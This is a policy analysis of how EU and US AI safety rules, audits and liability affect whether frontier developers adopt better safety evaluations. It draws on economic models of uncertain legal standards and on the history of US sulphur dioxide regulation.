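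Developers have begun to describe their work in the Code's terms. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that just before enforcement began, OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Such explanations help officials compare companies. They also encourage each company to organise its safety work under the same headings, whether or not those headings suit its newest methods.

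### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies that sign the Code can discuss its meaning with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce. Black calls repeated exchanges of this kind "regulatory conversations" and considers them essential for a broad duty to work.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at the meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how developers could study the use of their models after release and include the findings in their risk assessments. The AI Office also discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' safety frameworks, under which a company may consider advancing its own models' capabilities if a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. It said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

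That advice narrows what a signatory can safely do, although nobody has amended the Code. CADE's short summary doesn't define "exceptional", so companies that weren't at the meeting to ask have to guess what it means.

Signatories may also have been better prepared for enforcement. Five or six weeks after the meeting, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some about how companies monitor models after release. The Code already covered monitoring, but the signatories had just heard officials explain what useful monitoring looks like.

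In a statement published in *AI Act Documents*, the Code's drafters asked for this kind of guidance, urging the AI Office to keep explaining how to comply as new developments arise. They also said they wrote the chapter for only about five to 15 providers, a group small enough for officials to discuss each company's methods individually. Soder and Prović estimated in July 2025 that about 33 models already exceeded the Act's computing threshold. If the number of companies grows too, officials will have less time for each and more reason to rely on a common checklist.

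### What happens to a company that does not sign

The Act lets a company comply by adequate means other than the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a company that hasn't signed the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Such a company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about how it complies.

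For signatories, the European Commission focuses enforcement on whether they follow the Code. It also promised to treat them as acting in good faith if they hadn't implemented everything immediately after signing. The Commission says on its page about the Code's contents that signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways.

The FSA tried to avoid putting this kind of pressure on firms. Black explains that it approved some industry guidance as a "shield" but not a "sword". A firm could defend itself by showing it had followed the guidance, but the FSA would not hold a departure against the firm. The EU Code is a shield for signatories. A company that hasn't signed doesn't automatically break the law by departing from a measure, but it is asked to list and defend its departures in a gap analysis.

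In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". This is narrower than the Act, which requires companies to meet their legal duties, including Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU, so he has seen the process from their side, but his account is a lawyer's description, not an official ruling. If he is right, a company that rejects the Code still has to organise its answer to the AI Office around it.

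The record so far doesn't settle the question. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta hasn't signed. Meta said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal is therefore a dispute over how much the EU may demand, and is little evidence of how the AI Office would treat a company with a better evaluation.

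The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these companies only on 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler and 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and went to some of the most advanced developers, which the Commission hasn't named. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

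The second set suggests that avoiding officials attracts attention. It doesn't show that using a different safety method has the same effect, because those companies had left out a document that the Act requires. Companies may legally comply by other means, but the Commission's guidance makes clear that this takes more work. No one yet knows whether the AI Office will accept a new method from a company outside the Code.

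For now, a developer with a better evaluation would probably do best to sign. A signatory can try a new method without defending its whole approach to compliance, as long as it keeps a written justification.

### American laws that reward a framework

Some US states reach a similar result by offering legal protection to companies that follow a published framework. They usually choose the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 as voluntary advice. It groups a company's work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets the company decide how much risk to accept.

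Colorado's 2024 AI Act required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or give a loan. A company that found and fixed a violation had a defence if it otherwise followed the latest version of NIST's framework, or another recognised framework that was at least as demanding. Legislators postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, and the governor continued to press for a rewrite. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of how lawmakers design such a defence than of how companies respond to one.

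Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It mostly bans deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with either NIST's generative AI profile (a companion to the main framework) or another recognised framework. The Act separately protects companies that discover a violation through red-teaming.

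These protections probably do little to tie companies to a particular test, because a company can put either a newly published evaluation or an old one under "measure" without asking anyone. They do reward a particular way of organising the work, since a company's own framework, however good, may not count as "recognised" until other organisations have adopted or endorsed it.

California's S.B. 53 applies lighter pressure. Large developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices into their frameworks. They don't have to follow any particular standard, but if a company ignored a well-known one, the omission would be obvious in its public framework.

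### Why auditors need something to check against

Audits push harder towards named methods because auditors need criteria. Illinois S.B. 315 requires outside scrutiny, and an auditor reporting on a developer under this kind of duty can't just write that its safety work seems sensible. Professional assurance standards call for criteria that are suitable and available to the report's readers.

The auditor could take the criteria from the developer's own safety framework and check whether the developer did what it promised. This leaves the developer free to change its methods, but a developer with modest promises will find it easier to pass. Or the auditor can borrow criteria from NIST, an international standard or the EU Code. Once a few auditors have agreed on a list, developers will probably prepare for it, even if no official has endorsed it.

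New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain an independent "bias audit" before using an automated hiring tool. City officials then issued rules that went as far as specifying which figures the auditor must calculate. For a tool that selects candidates, the main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.80.

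In practice, the open requirement for an "audit" has become a requirement to calculate a ratio. The rules make audits cheap and easy to compare, and an auditor may add other tests. But a newer method, such as one that checks whether the tool predicts job performance equally well for men and women, can't replace the ratio, so an employer that wants to use it has to pay for both.

### What slower companies gain

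The drift toward named methods can also help, by bringing good practice to companies that would otherwise do without it. The 2025 study that mapped industry practice to the Code's third draft suggests that most of the draft's safety measures were already in use, at least on paper, at several developers, so the Code could spread them to the rest.

The study can't show how much safer that would make anyone. A sentence about red-teaming in a policy document doesn't show that the company does it well, and the study didn't measure whether companies followed their documents. It does suggest that the drafters mostly chose measures that companies considered feasible.

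Detailed requirements can also give safety staff more influence inside a company. Black notes that a compliance officer finds it easier to refuse a colleague when a rule is precise, because nobody can argue about what it means. An AI safety team that asks to delay a launch for two more weeks of testing may be overruled if it can only cite a general duty to manage risk. It has a better chance if it can show that the planned elicitation falls short of the Code's appendix.

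Some named requirements create openings for new research. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code's rules on outside evaluators. Developers must use qualified independent evaluators unless their model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or they can't find such evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators need adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

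This requirement specifies whom the developer must involve and what to show them, but not which test to use. Evaluators with access to a model's internals can try techniques that outsiders can't apply through a chat window. If they find something the developer's own tests missed, the developer has a strong reason to adopt their method. The exemptions weaken the requirement, though, especially if there are so few qualified evaluators that companies can often say they found none.

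### When convergence turns into entrenchment

Developers may all use the same method simply because it is good. The method is entrenched when a developer has a better one but can't practically switch to it. Whether a developer can switch depends on whether the regulator will accept the better method, and on how much time and money it takes to win that acceptance.

As a rough guide, a company that looks only at its own costs will replace a named method if

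saving from the new method > cost of proving it + (chance of rejection × cost of rejection)

Suppose a new evaluation saves €2m a year and finds the same dangers as the old one. Proving to officials that it finds the same dangers costs €500,000, so the company gains €1.5m in the first year if they accept it. If they reject it, the release is delayed and the company loses €50m. On that basis, the company should switch only if the chance of rejection is below 3%, since 3% of €50m is €1.5m. If lawyers put the chance at 10%, the company keeps the old method. If the regulator has publicly accepted a similar method and the chance falls to 1%, the company switches.

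A company has less reason to switch to a method that finds more dangers but costs more. Adopting it saves no money, so even if the company were certain the method would be accepted, it would need another motive, such as a duty to keep up with the state of the art or fear of an accident. A company may also run both the old and new methods, which avoids rejection but uses staff and computing power that could have gone to further research.

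The table compares what a firm has to do under several of the regimes to use a method other than the published one.

| Regime | What the firm must do | When it learns whether the method counts |
|---|---|---|
| UK approved codes of practice | Be ready to prove in court that it met the duty another way | After an inspector objects or someone gets hurt |
| Australian building code | Agree a design brief and produce the evidence it calls for | Before construction |
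| China's TC260-003 (2024) | Record "does not conform", then explain and prove its method | When officials review the filing |
| EU Code, for a signatory | Keep a written justification | If the AI Office asks for it and responds |
| EU AI Act, without signing the Code | Report its measures and explain how they meet the Act | After the AI Office has assessed the explanation |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Show that it followed another recognised framework that is at least as demanding | When the attorney general brings a case |

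Australia gives the clearest answer at the best time, but the applicant has to pay for the evidence. An EU signatory can start using a new method immediately and at little cost, but may wait a long time to find out whether the AI Office agrees. The wait matters less when the method is a cheap addition to existing tests than when it replaces one, because dropping the familiar test exposes the company.

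Quick decisions on new methods matter more in AI than in construction. If a developer releases a model every three months and officials take nine months to accept a new evaluation, the developer will have tested three more models with the old one. By then the new evaluation may be out of date too. The decisions also need to be public, because otherwise the second company to use a method faces the same doubts as the first and has to pay to prove the method again.

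## Whether open duties reward stronger methods or the least that will pass

An open duty lets a developer use a stronger method than its rivals, but doesn't necessarily reward it for doing so. A regulator usually either accepts a firm's work or finds it inadequate. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that a firm gets no benefit from clearing the legal threshold by a wide margin. A firm that knew exactly where the threshold was would do just enough to meet it. Under an open duty the firm has to guess, and it may do much more than the regulator requires or nothing at all.

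### How uncertainty changes a firm's effort

The standard model of this choice comes from Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). An earlier working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), sets out the mathematics.

In a simplified version, a firm chooses an amount of safety effort *x*, which costs *C*(*x*). If a regulator later judges that effort inadequate, the firm pays a penalty *D*. The firm picks the *x* that minimises

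*C*(*x*) + *D* × (probability that the required level is above *x*)

Suppose each unit of effort costs a firm 1 and the penalty is 100. The firm expects the regulator to require about 50 units, with the possible levels following a bell curve around that number. The firm gains from one more unit of effort if it cuts the chance of a penalty by more than 1 percentage point, because each point reduces the expected penalty by 1.

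If the standard deviation is 5, the firm has a fairly good idea of what the regulator wants. Around 50, one more unit cuts the chance of a penalty by about 8 percentage points. The gain shrinks as the firm goes higher, and falls to 1 percentage point at about 60. The firm stops there, ten units above the level it expects the regulator to require.

If the standard deviation is 45, even the most useful unit of work cuts the chance of failing by only about 0.9 percentage points. That unit costs more than it saves, so the firm does nothing. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 86.7, because the firm will probably pay the penalty. Doing 50 units of work would raise the expected cost to 100, because the firm would pay for the work and still have an even chance of failing.

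| Standard deviation of the required level | Cheapest effort for the firm | Chance of a penalty at that effort | Expected cost at that effort | Expected cost of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.2 | 2% | 62.3 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 5% | 71.4 | 100.0 |
| 20 | 73.5 | 12% | 85.5 | 99.4 |
| 25 | 74.2 | 17% | 90.9 | 97.7 |
| 45 | 0 | 87% | 86.7 | 86.7 |

Some uncertainty therefore makes the firm more careful. But when the standard deviation passes about 30, the firm's best choice drops suddenly from about 73 units to none. Real firms would give up at different points, since their costs and guesses differ.

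An open duty thus rewards stronger methods only when firms can predict that better work will be recognised. They don't need to know the exact threshold, but extra work must noticeably improve their chances of meeting it. A larger penalty can make up for some uncertainty. With a penalty of 200 and a standard deviation of 45, the firm minimises its expected total cost at about 98 units of effort. But a very small penalty won't prompt any work, even when the requirement is clear. If the penalty is 20, a firm that knows the required level is 50 will still do nothing.

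### Penalties for a near miss

Calfee and Craswell mainly studied damages that depend on the harm, rather than a fixed penalty. Their example is a railway whose sparks might set fire to nearby fields. Let *x* now be the risk the railway creates, *L*(*x*) the expected harm to others and *F*(*x*) the chance that a court finds the risk excessive. The best level of risk for society is *x*\*, where the added harm from slightly more risk equals the added benefit.

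If a railway that loses in court must pay for all the harm, it will be more careful than *x*\* when

*F*′(*x*\*) × *L*(*x*\*) > [1 − *F*(*x*\*)] × *L*′(*x*\*)

The left side is the railway's gain from taking slightly less risk, because doing so makes it less likely to have to pay for everything. The right side is the extra harm from taking slightly more risk, multiplied by the chance that the railway never pays for it.

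If the court charges only for harm above the permitted level, a slight violation costs almost nothing, so the left side disappears. The railway then takes too much risk whenever it has some chance of escaping liability. A penalty that starts near zero and grows with the severity of the violation therefore gives firms little reason to leave a safety margin.

Firms can take too much or too little care even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction. Too little care is most likely when the best level of risk is almost zero. This is worrying for advanced AI, because society would presumably accept only a very low chance of catastrophe. Firms that dislike risk will be somewhat more careful than the formula suggests, at least when they would have to pay for all the harm.

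Over time, lawyers can also move firms toward the least that will pass. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on how firms respond to unclear law, finds that firms tend to take more compliant positions when the law is clearer, but that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance. One likely reason is that advisers learn from each case how little a regulator will accept, and sell that knowledge to other clients.

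### When a better test brings bad news

In the model, the only drawback of effort for the firm is the money it costs. But a stronger evaluation can also reveal a danger that the firm then has to deal with. Employers who had studied their noise levels found themselves in this position in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*.

Suppose a new evaluation costs a firm 1 unit and lowers its chance of a penalty by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5 units to the firm. The firm should buy the evaluation if those are the only effects. If there is also a 20% chance that the evaluation reveals a danger that costs 40 units to fix, the firm expects to spend another 8 units, so running the evaluation leaves it 4 units worse off.

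The firm might still run the test if it expected to pay for the harm that an unnoticed danger could cause.

### When officials can't tell strong work from weak

A firm may know what the regulator wants but doubt that officials can tell whether the firm has done it. According to Calfee and Craswell, errors in measuring what a firm did affect its incentives in the same way as uncertainty about the standard.

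If the two kinds of error are independent, their variances add. Suppose the required level has a standard deviation of 20 and the official's estimate of the firm's effort has a standard deviation of 25. With either error alone, the firm would still do more than 70 units of work. Together they give a standard deviation of √(20² + 25²), or about 32, and the firm gives up. Hiring officials who estimate effort more accurately could then restore the incentive without changing the duty.

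Officials who can't judge quality may go by what they can easily see, such as the number of tests or the length of a report. A developer would then do better to run ten familiar benchmarks than one difficult human trial.

### What S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act judge

California's S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but legislators then rewrote it to match California's law more closely. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

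The texts of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are very similar. Their main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft.

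The table applies the two laws to some invented cases.

| What the developer does | Does it break the law? |
|---|---|
| Publishes no framework | Yes |
| Promises a human trial before each release, then skips one | Yes, because it has broken its own framework |
| Promises only a simple question test, runs it and releases the model | Probably not, if the framework covers all ten subjects |
| Replaces a demanding test in its framework with an easier one | No, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days |
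| Makes a seriously misleading claim about how it manages catastrophic risk | Yes, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith |

The laws therefore require a developer to have a complete framework, make honest statements and keep its promises, but they don't set a level of safety that its practices must reach. Both laws mention the adequacy of safeguards only in requiring the framework to describe how the developer reviews it before release, and the developer decides what is adequate.

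The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The rewritten Act has no such prohibition.

In the model's terms, these laws leave a developer fairly certain about what it must do, because it sets the required level itself. But this also means it can set that level at 10 instead of 50.

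The penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. A $5 million test isn't worth running just to avoid one $1 million penalty. Both states set the amount according to severity, so a slight violation may cost much less than the maximum.

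### Why precise promises are riskier than vague ones

Suppose one developer promises to run a trial with at least 100 volunteers before each release, and another promises "appropriate human studies where relevant". Both then cancel a trial to meet a launch date. The first has clearly violated its framework, while the second can argue that no study was relevant. A careful lawyer would therefore recommend the second wording, even to a company that intends to run every trial.

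New York limits vague wording by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase missing from the matching sentence in California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that a new office in New York's financial services department can also make rules. It can consider requiring developers to report or publish more. The office will sit inside a financial regulator, but developers must pay its costs, which could help it hire people who understand AI evaluations.

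Both states also require each new model to come with a report summarising the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer with a vague framework still has to disclose some of what it did. Researchers can use these reports to show that a test was weak, although the developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security from them.

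As a further check, California protects employees who work on serious AI risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, even if their employer has followed its framework. New York's final law has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### How Anthropic loosened its own commitments

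Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under this "if-then" policy, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability level. The policy also implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't introduce them in time.

Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better methods. To meet its own standard for protection against chemical and biological weapons, it built classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and it activated the standard in May 2025. Some other companies later introduced similar classifiers.

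This is the company's account of its own success, but it fits the model well. Staff knew roughly what they had to build, and failure could have blocked a launch. A fairly precise commitment helped bring a new method into routine use.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The main changes, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were that the company dropped the language that implied a pause and moved some stronger future protections into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. These include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model. The company kept its existing protections.

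Anthropic gave several reasons:

- **Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.
- **It couldn't meet some future requirements alone.** It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".
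- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of danger would lead to rules for every company, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have defeated the policy's purpose. Williams and Freund report two more of its arguments. The first is that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies might take the lead. The second is that because reaching a threshold would have triggered burdensome safeguards or a pause, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Tests that can produce unwelcome results raise the same problem, and here a developer has acknowledged it in its own case.

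Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their policies too. They also criticise Anthropic for still largely judging its own progress. But they note that the old policy already had a clause letting the company lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. After first reacting negatively, they concluded that openly changing a promise was better than leaving one in place that the company wouldn't follow.

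Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, similarly writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although readers could easily think it had bound itself.

The new version adds two kinds of public document. A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" lists goals, such as finding a better way to red-team models than Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which has hundreds of participants. These goals aren't binding, but the company promises to grade its progress publicly. "Risk Reports", due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it decided to proceed.

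Anthropic has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its duties under laws such as S.B. 53. A company can therefore publish ambitious goals in one document and legally enforceable promises in another. This separation is consistent with the laws' incentives, but doesn't show why Anthropic chose it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July 2026, so a developer can change its own rules far faster than a legislature could.

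### How much developers' tests differ

Developers differed widely in what they reported about elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison. In the table, "weapons tests" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

| Developer and model | Repeated attempts or extra computing power | Software tools and supporting programs | Improved prompts | Version trained not to refuse |
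|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cyber, weapons and alignment tests | Cyber and weapons tests | Weapons tests | Weapons tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Cyber and AI self-improvement tests | Tools in cyber tests; supporting programs in unspecified tests | Unspecified tests | Unspecified tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber, AI research and deception tests | Cyber, AI research and deception tests | Weapons and cyber tests | None listed |
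| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, one model each | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Even when two developers used the same technique, they applied it differently. OpenAI counted a cyber task as solved if GPT-5 succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 attempts.

These choices can reverse the result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 5% for one attempt, 46% for 12 and 92% for 50. A developer that tries once will probably report that the model can't do the task. A more careful developer that tries 50 times will probably report that it can, and will then have to deal with the danger.

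The comparison covers only what companies disclosed about models from 2025. Some of the five that mentioned nothing may have used these techniques privately, and the companies may have changed their methods since. But S.B. 53 alone would not require them to use the same number of attempts. It requires a summary of the assessment, which a developer could provide after trying each task once.

### Does any US law require adequate practice?

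The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of frontier AI. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

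The claim about existing law holds for S.B. 53 and RAISE, since neither allows a penalty just because a developer's practices are weak. Illinois's S.B. 315 adds mandatory outside evaluation, but that alone doesn't require a developer to make its model safe enough, and CSIS still describes the bill's requirements as similarly light-touch.

ARI's wording is too broad if it covers general law. Both S.B. 53 and RAISE leave other legal duties in place, so a victim can still sue a developer for negligence. A court would then judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate by asking if it took reasonable care, but normally only after someone had been harmed.

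The federal government has also stopped releases without a law that defines adequate safety. According to ARI, in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Losing a launch costs far more than $1 million, so developers have a strong reason to satisfy officials. But if they can't tell which safety work officials would accept, they may spend on lobbying instead of better evaluations. ARI wants clear rules for when the government can restrict a model, which would make the reward for good safety work more predictable.

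### Rewards that don't come from a regulator

Developers may still have reasons besides legal duties to use better methods. The elicitation comparison gives this some support, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported fairly elaborate techniques before California or the EU could fine them for weak compliance. Reputation may be part of the reason, since all three publish safety research and compete for staff who care about it.

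Competition can also spread a method. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and it can introduce them at a similar cost. If other companies made the same promise, a cheap improvement could spread through the industry without a mandate, but an expensive one would still need a company willing to spend more than its rivals.

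Liability can impose a much larger penalty than S.B. 53 does. A developer that expects to pay $500 million after an accident could justify spending up to $5 million to cut the chance of that accident by one percentage point. The incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay, which is likely for the worst catastrophes.

Customers reward some kinds of safety more than others. A bank has good reason to choose a model that doesn't leak its data or let attackers into its systems. It has much less reason to pay extra because the developer ran a better test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons, since most of the harm from those weapons would fall on strangers. Some customers may prefer a less careful developer if its model refuses fewer requests.

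Insurers could reward better methods before anyone gets hurt by charging lower premiums to developers that test more thoroughly. But they would first need to tell strong tests from weak ones, a problem officials also face. ARI says an independent market for checking developers' safety doesn't exist yet, though some proposals would create one by licensing competing private verifiers. Insurers also have few past claims to work from. Until someone can show that 50 attempts at a task predict losses better than one attempt, an insurer has little basis to offer a developer a discount for making 50.

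## What pollution and energy rules show about the direction of research

The AI rules now in force are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on safety research. Economists have measured how research changed under pollution and energy rules, some of which date from the 1970s and left detailed records of patents, equipment and costs. The best-documented case is sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants in the US. The federal government regulated these emissions in three different ways, so researchers can compare what people invented under each.

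### A performance standard that only one method could meet

Coal contains sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide when the coal burns. The gas irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes the gas from the exhaust before the exhaust reaches the chimney. In the most common type, wet limestone reacts with the gas and holds it in a solid or liquid waste. A plant can also buy low-sulphur coal, or coal that a supplier has cleaned, but commercial cleaning removes less than 30% of the sulphur, according to *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005).

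From 1971, a new plant could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in its coal, and it could choose how to meet that limit. In 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also began requiring new plants to remove a percentage of the gas. A plant had to either remove 90% and stay under 1.2 pounds, or remove 70% and stay under 0.6 pounds.

The requirement to remove 90% of emissions was stated as an outcome, but in effect it prescribed a method, because only a scrubber could remove that much. A plant whose coal would give off just 0.5 pounds untreated would still have broken the rule without a scrubber, while a plant whose coal gave off 8 pounds could remove 90%, emit 0.8 pounds and comply. This was partly deliberate. According to Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, the percentage was meant to protect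 the jobs of miners who dug high-sulphur coal.

In 1990 Congress repealed the percentage requirement and capped total emissions. The dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton they emitted from 1995, and most other plants did from 2000. A plant that emitted less than its allocation could sell its spare permits.

| Rule | What a plant had to do | Methods that could meet it | What it gained by removing more |
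|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Emit at most 1.2 pounds per million thermal units | Low-sulphur coal, cleaned coal or a scrubber | Nothing |
| 1979 | Remove 70% to 90% of the gas and stay under a limit | A scrubber | Nothing |
| 1990 | Hold a permit for each ton emitted | Any | Permits to sell, or fewer to buy |

The last column matters most for research. Suppose a plant's coal would release 100,000 tons a year. A scrubber that removes 95% instead of 90% cuts emissions from 10,000 tons to 5,000. That improvement was worth nothing to the plant under the 1979 rule, but it was worth $500,000 a year at a permit price of $100 a ton, about the level prices fell to in the 1990s.

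### Cheaper scrubbers or better ones

David Popp, an economist at Syracuse University, tested whether inventors responded to this difference. He collected US patents on sulphur dioxide control from 1900 to 1997 and matched them with a government survey of power plants covering 1985 to 1997. The survey recorded when each scrubber started work, what share of the gas it removed and what it cost to run. He dropped the weakest scrubbers and some with unclear regulatory histories, which left 180.

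He then estimated how much patented knowledge was available when each plant installed its scrubber. New patents take time to spread and old ones become obsolete, so in his main calculation a patent that is *s* years old has the weight

e^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25(*s* + 1)))

Each patent's weight starts at 0.22, peaks at 0.48 after four years and falls to about 0.13 after twenty. Adding up the weighted patents gives a stock of knowledge for each year. Because the rules affect how much people invent, Popp predicted the stock from the rules and from coal and permit prices, and used that prediction instead of the actual stock. He also compared scrubbers installed in different years, allowing for the price of low-sulphur coal, the type of coal each scrubber was designed for and the regulations the plant faced.

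| | Patents of 1972–1978 | Patents of 1979–1991 | Patents of 1992–1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number per year | 74.9 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| Gain in removal from one patent, after four years | 0.0003 points | 0.0003 points | 0.024 points |
| Gain in removal from one year's patents | 0.03 points | 0.02 points | 1.58 points |

(The periods start about two years after each change in the law, because a patent takes that long to be granted.)

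Scrubber patents from before the 1990 law did almost nothing to improve removal, but they did cut running costs. After four years, the average patent saved a plant about $4,100 a year. Together, 71 such patents would save about $290,000, nearly a tenth of the average running cost of $3.05 million. Patents from the 1990s saved more, about $6,400 each, and also made scrubbers more effective.

The raw counts show the pattern too. Of the 41 scrubbers installed under the 1979 rule, 18 were rated at exactly 90% removal, and only seven were rated higher. Of the 26 installed under the 1990 law, 19 removed at least 95%.

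This evidence calls for caution because it covers only twenty-six plants, all of which had chosen to install scrubbers when they could have bought cleaner coal. Taylor and her co-authors say that power companies typically switched fuel at many plants and put very effective scrubbers on a few to offset the rest, so the 1990s scrubbers weren't a typical selection. The 1990 law also rewarded high removal in addition to the ordinary permit market, by giving extra permits to plants whose equipment removed at least 90%.

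The best scrubbers had also reached 95% by 1989, before the law changed, so some of the improvement Popp found may come from plants buying scrubbers that were already on sale. To check, he assumed that patents spread much more slowly and have their greatest effect after 17 years, so that inventions from the late 1970s would affect removal in the mid-1990s. The older patents still had almost no effect. That makes delayed adoption a less likely explanation, but because the method measures the average patent, it can't rule out that a few old inventions had a large effect.

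Under the 1979 rule, either inventors had little reason to develop a better scrubber or plants had little reason to install one. The difference matters less for research uptake than for the economics of invention, because either problem kept better technology out of use.

### Why strict rules still produced a lot of invention

Taylor and colleagues judge the older rules more favourably. They studied what led people to invent sulphur dioxide controls, using patents, research budgets, conference papers, plant costs and interviews with experts.

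Power stations in London had used scrubbers since 1926, and US agencies had paid for research on them since the 1950s, but inventors filed no more than four relevant US patents a year before the late 1960s. After Congress passed national air-quality requirements in 1970, inventors filed at least 76 every year. The number of US scrubber suppliers grew from one to sixteen during the 1970s. Even an expected rule could increase patenting, as patents peaked in 1988 after a serious but failed attempt in the Senate to tighten the law.

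Taylor and colleagues also compared patents with the dates of laws and with public research spending. The laws, including the failed bill, explained 64% of the variation in their narrower collection of 1,237 patents and 39% in a broader one of 2,681. Public spending explained about 4% in the broader collection. The 64% probably overstates the laws' influence, because the researchers had to judge how long inventors would respond to each one. Public research doesn't always end in a patent, so the 4% probably understates its effect. According to their paper, an EPA-funded test site at the Shawnee power plant was key to the scrubbers now used around the world.

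Much of the improvement came after installation. Early scrubbers corroded and clogged, and operators sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite. Plants learned to hire chemical engineers or give operators specialist training. Across 88 US plants, each doubling of the total power generated with wet limestone scrubbers cut operating costs by 17%. Nobody could have learned this from a laboratory prototype, so a rule that forces firms to use an immature method can make that method mature.

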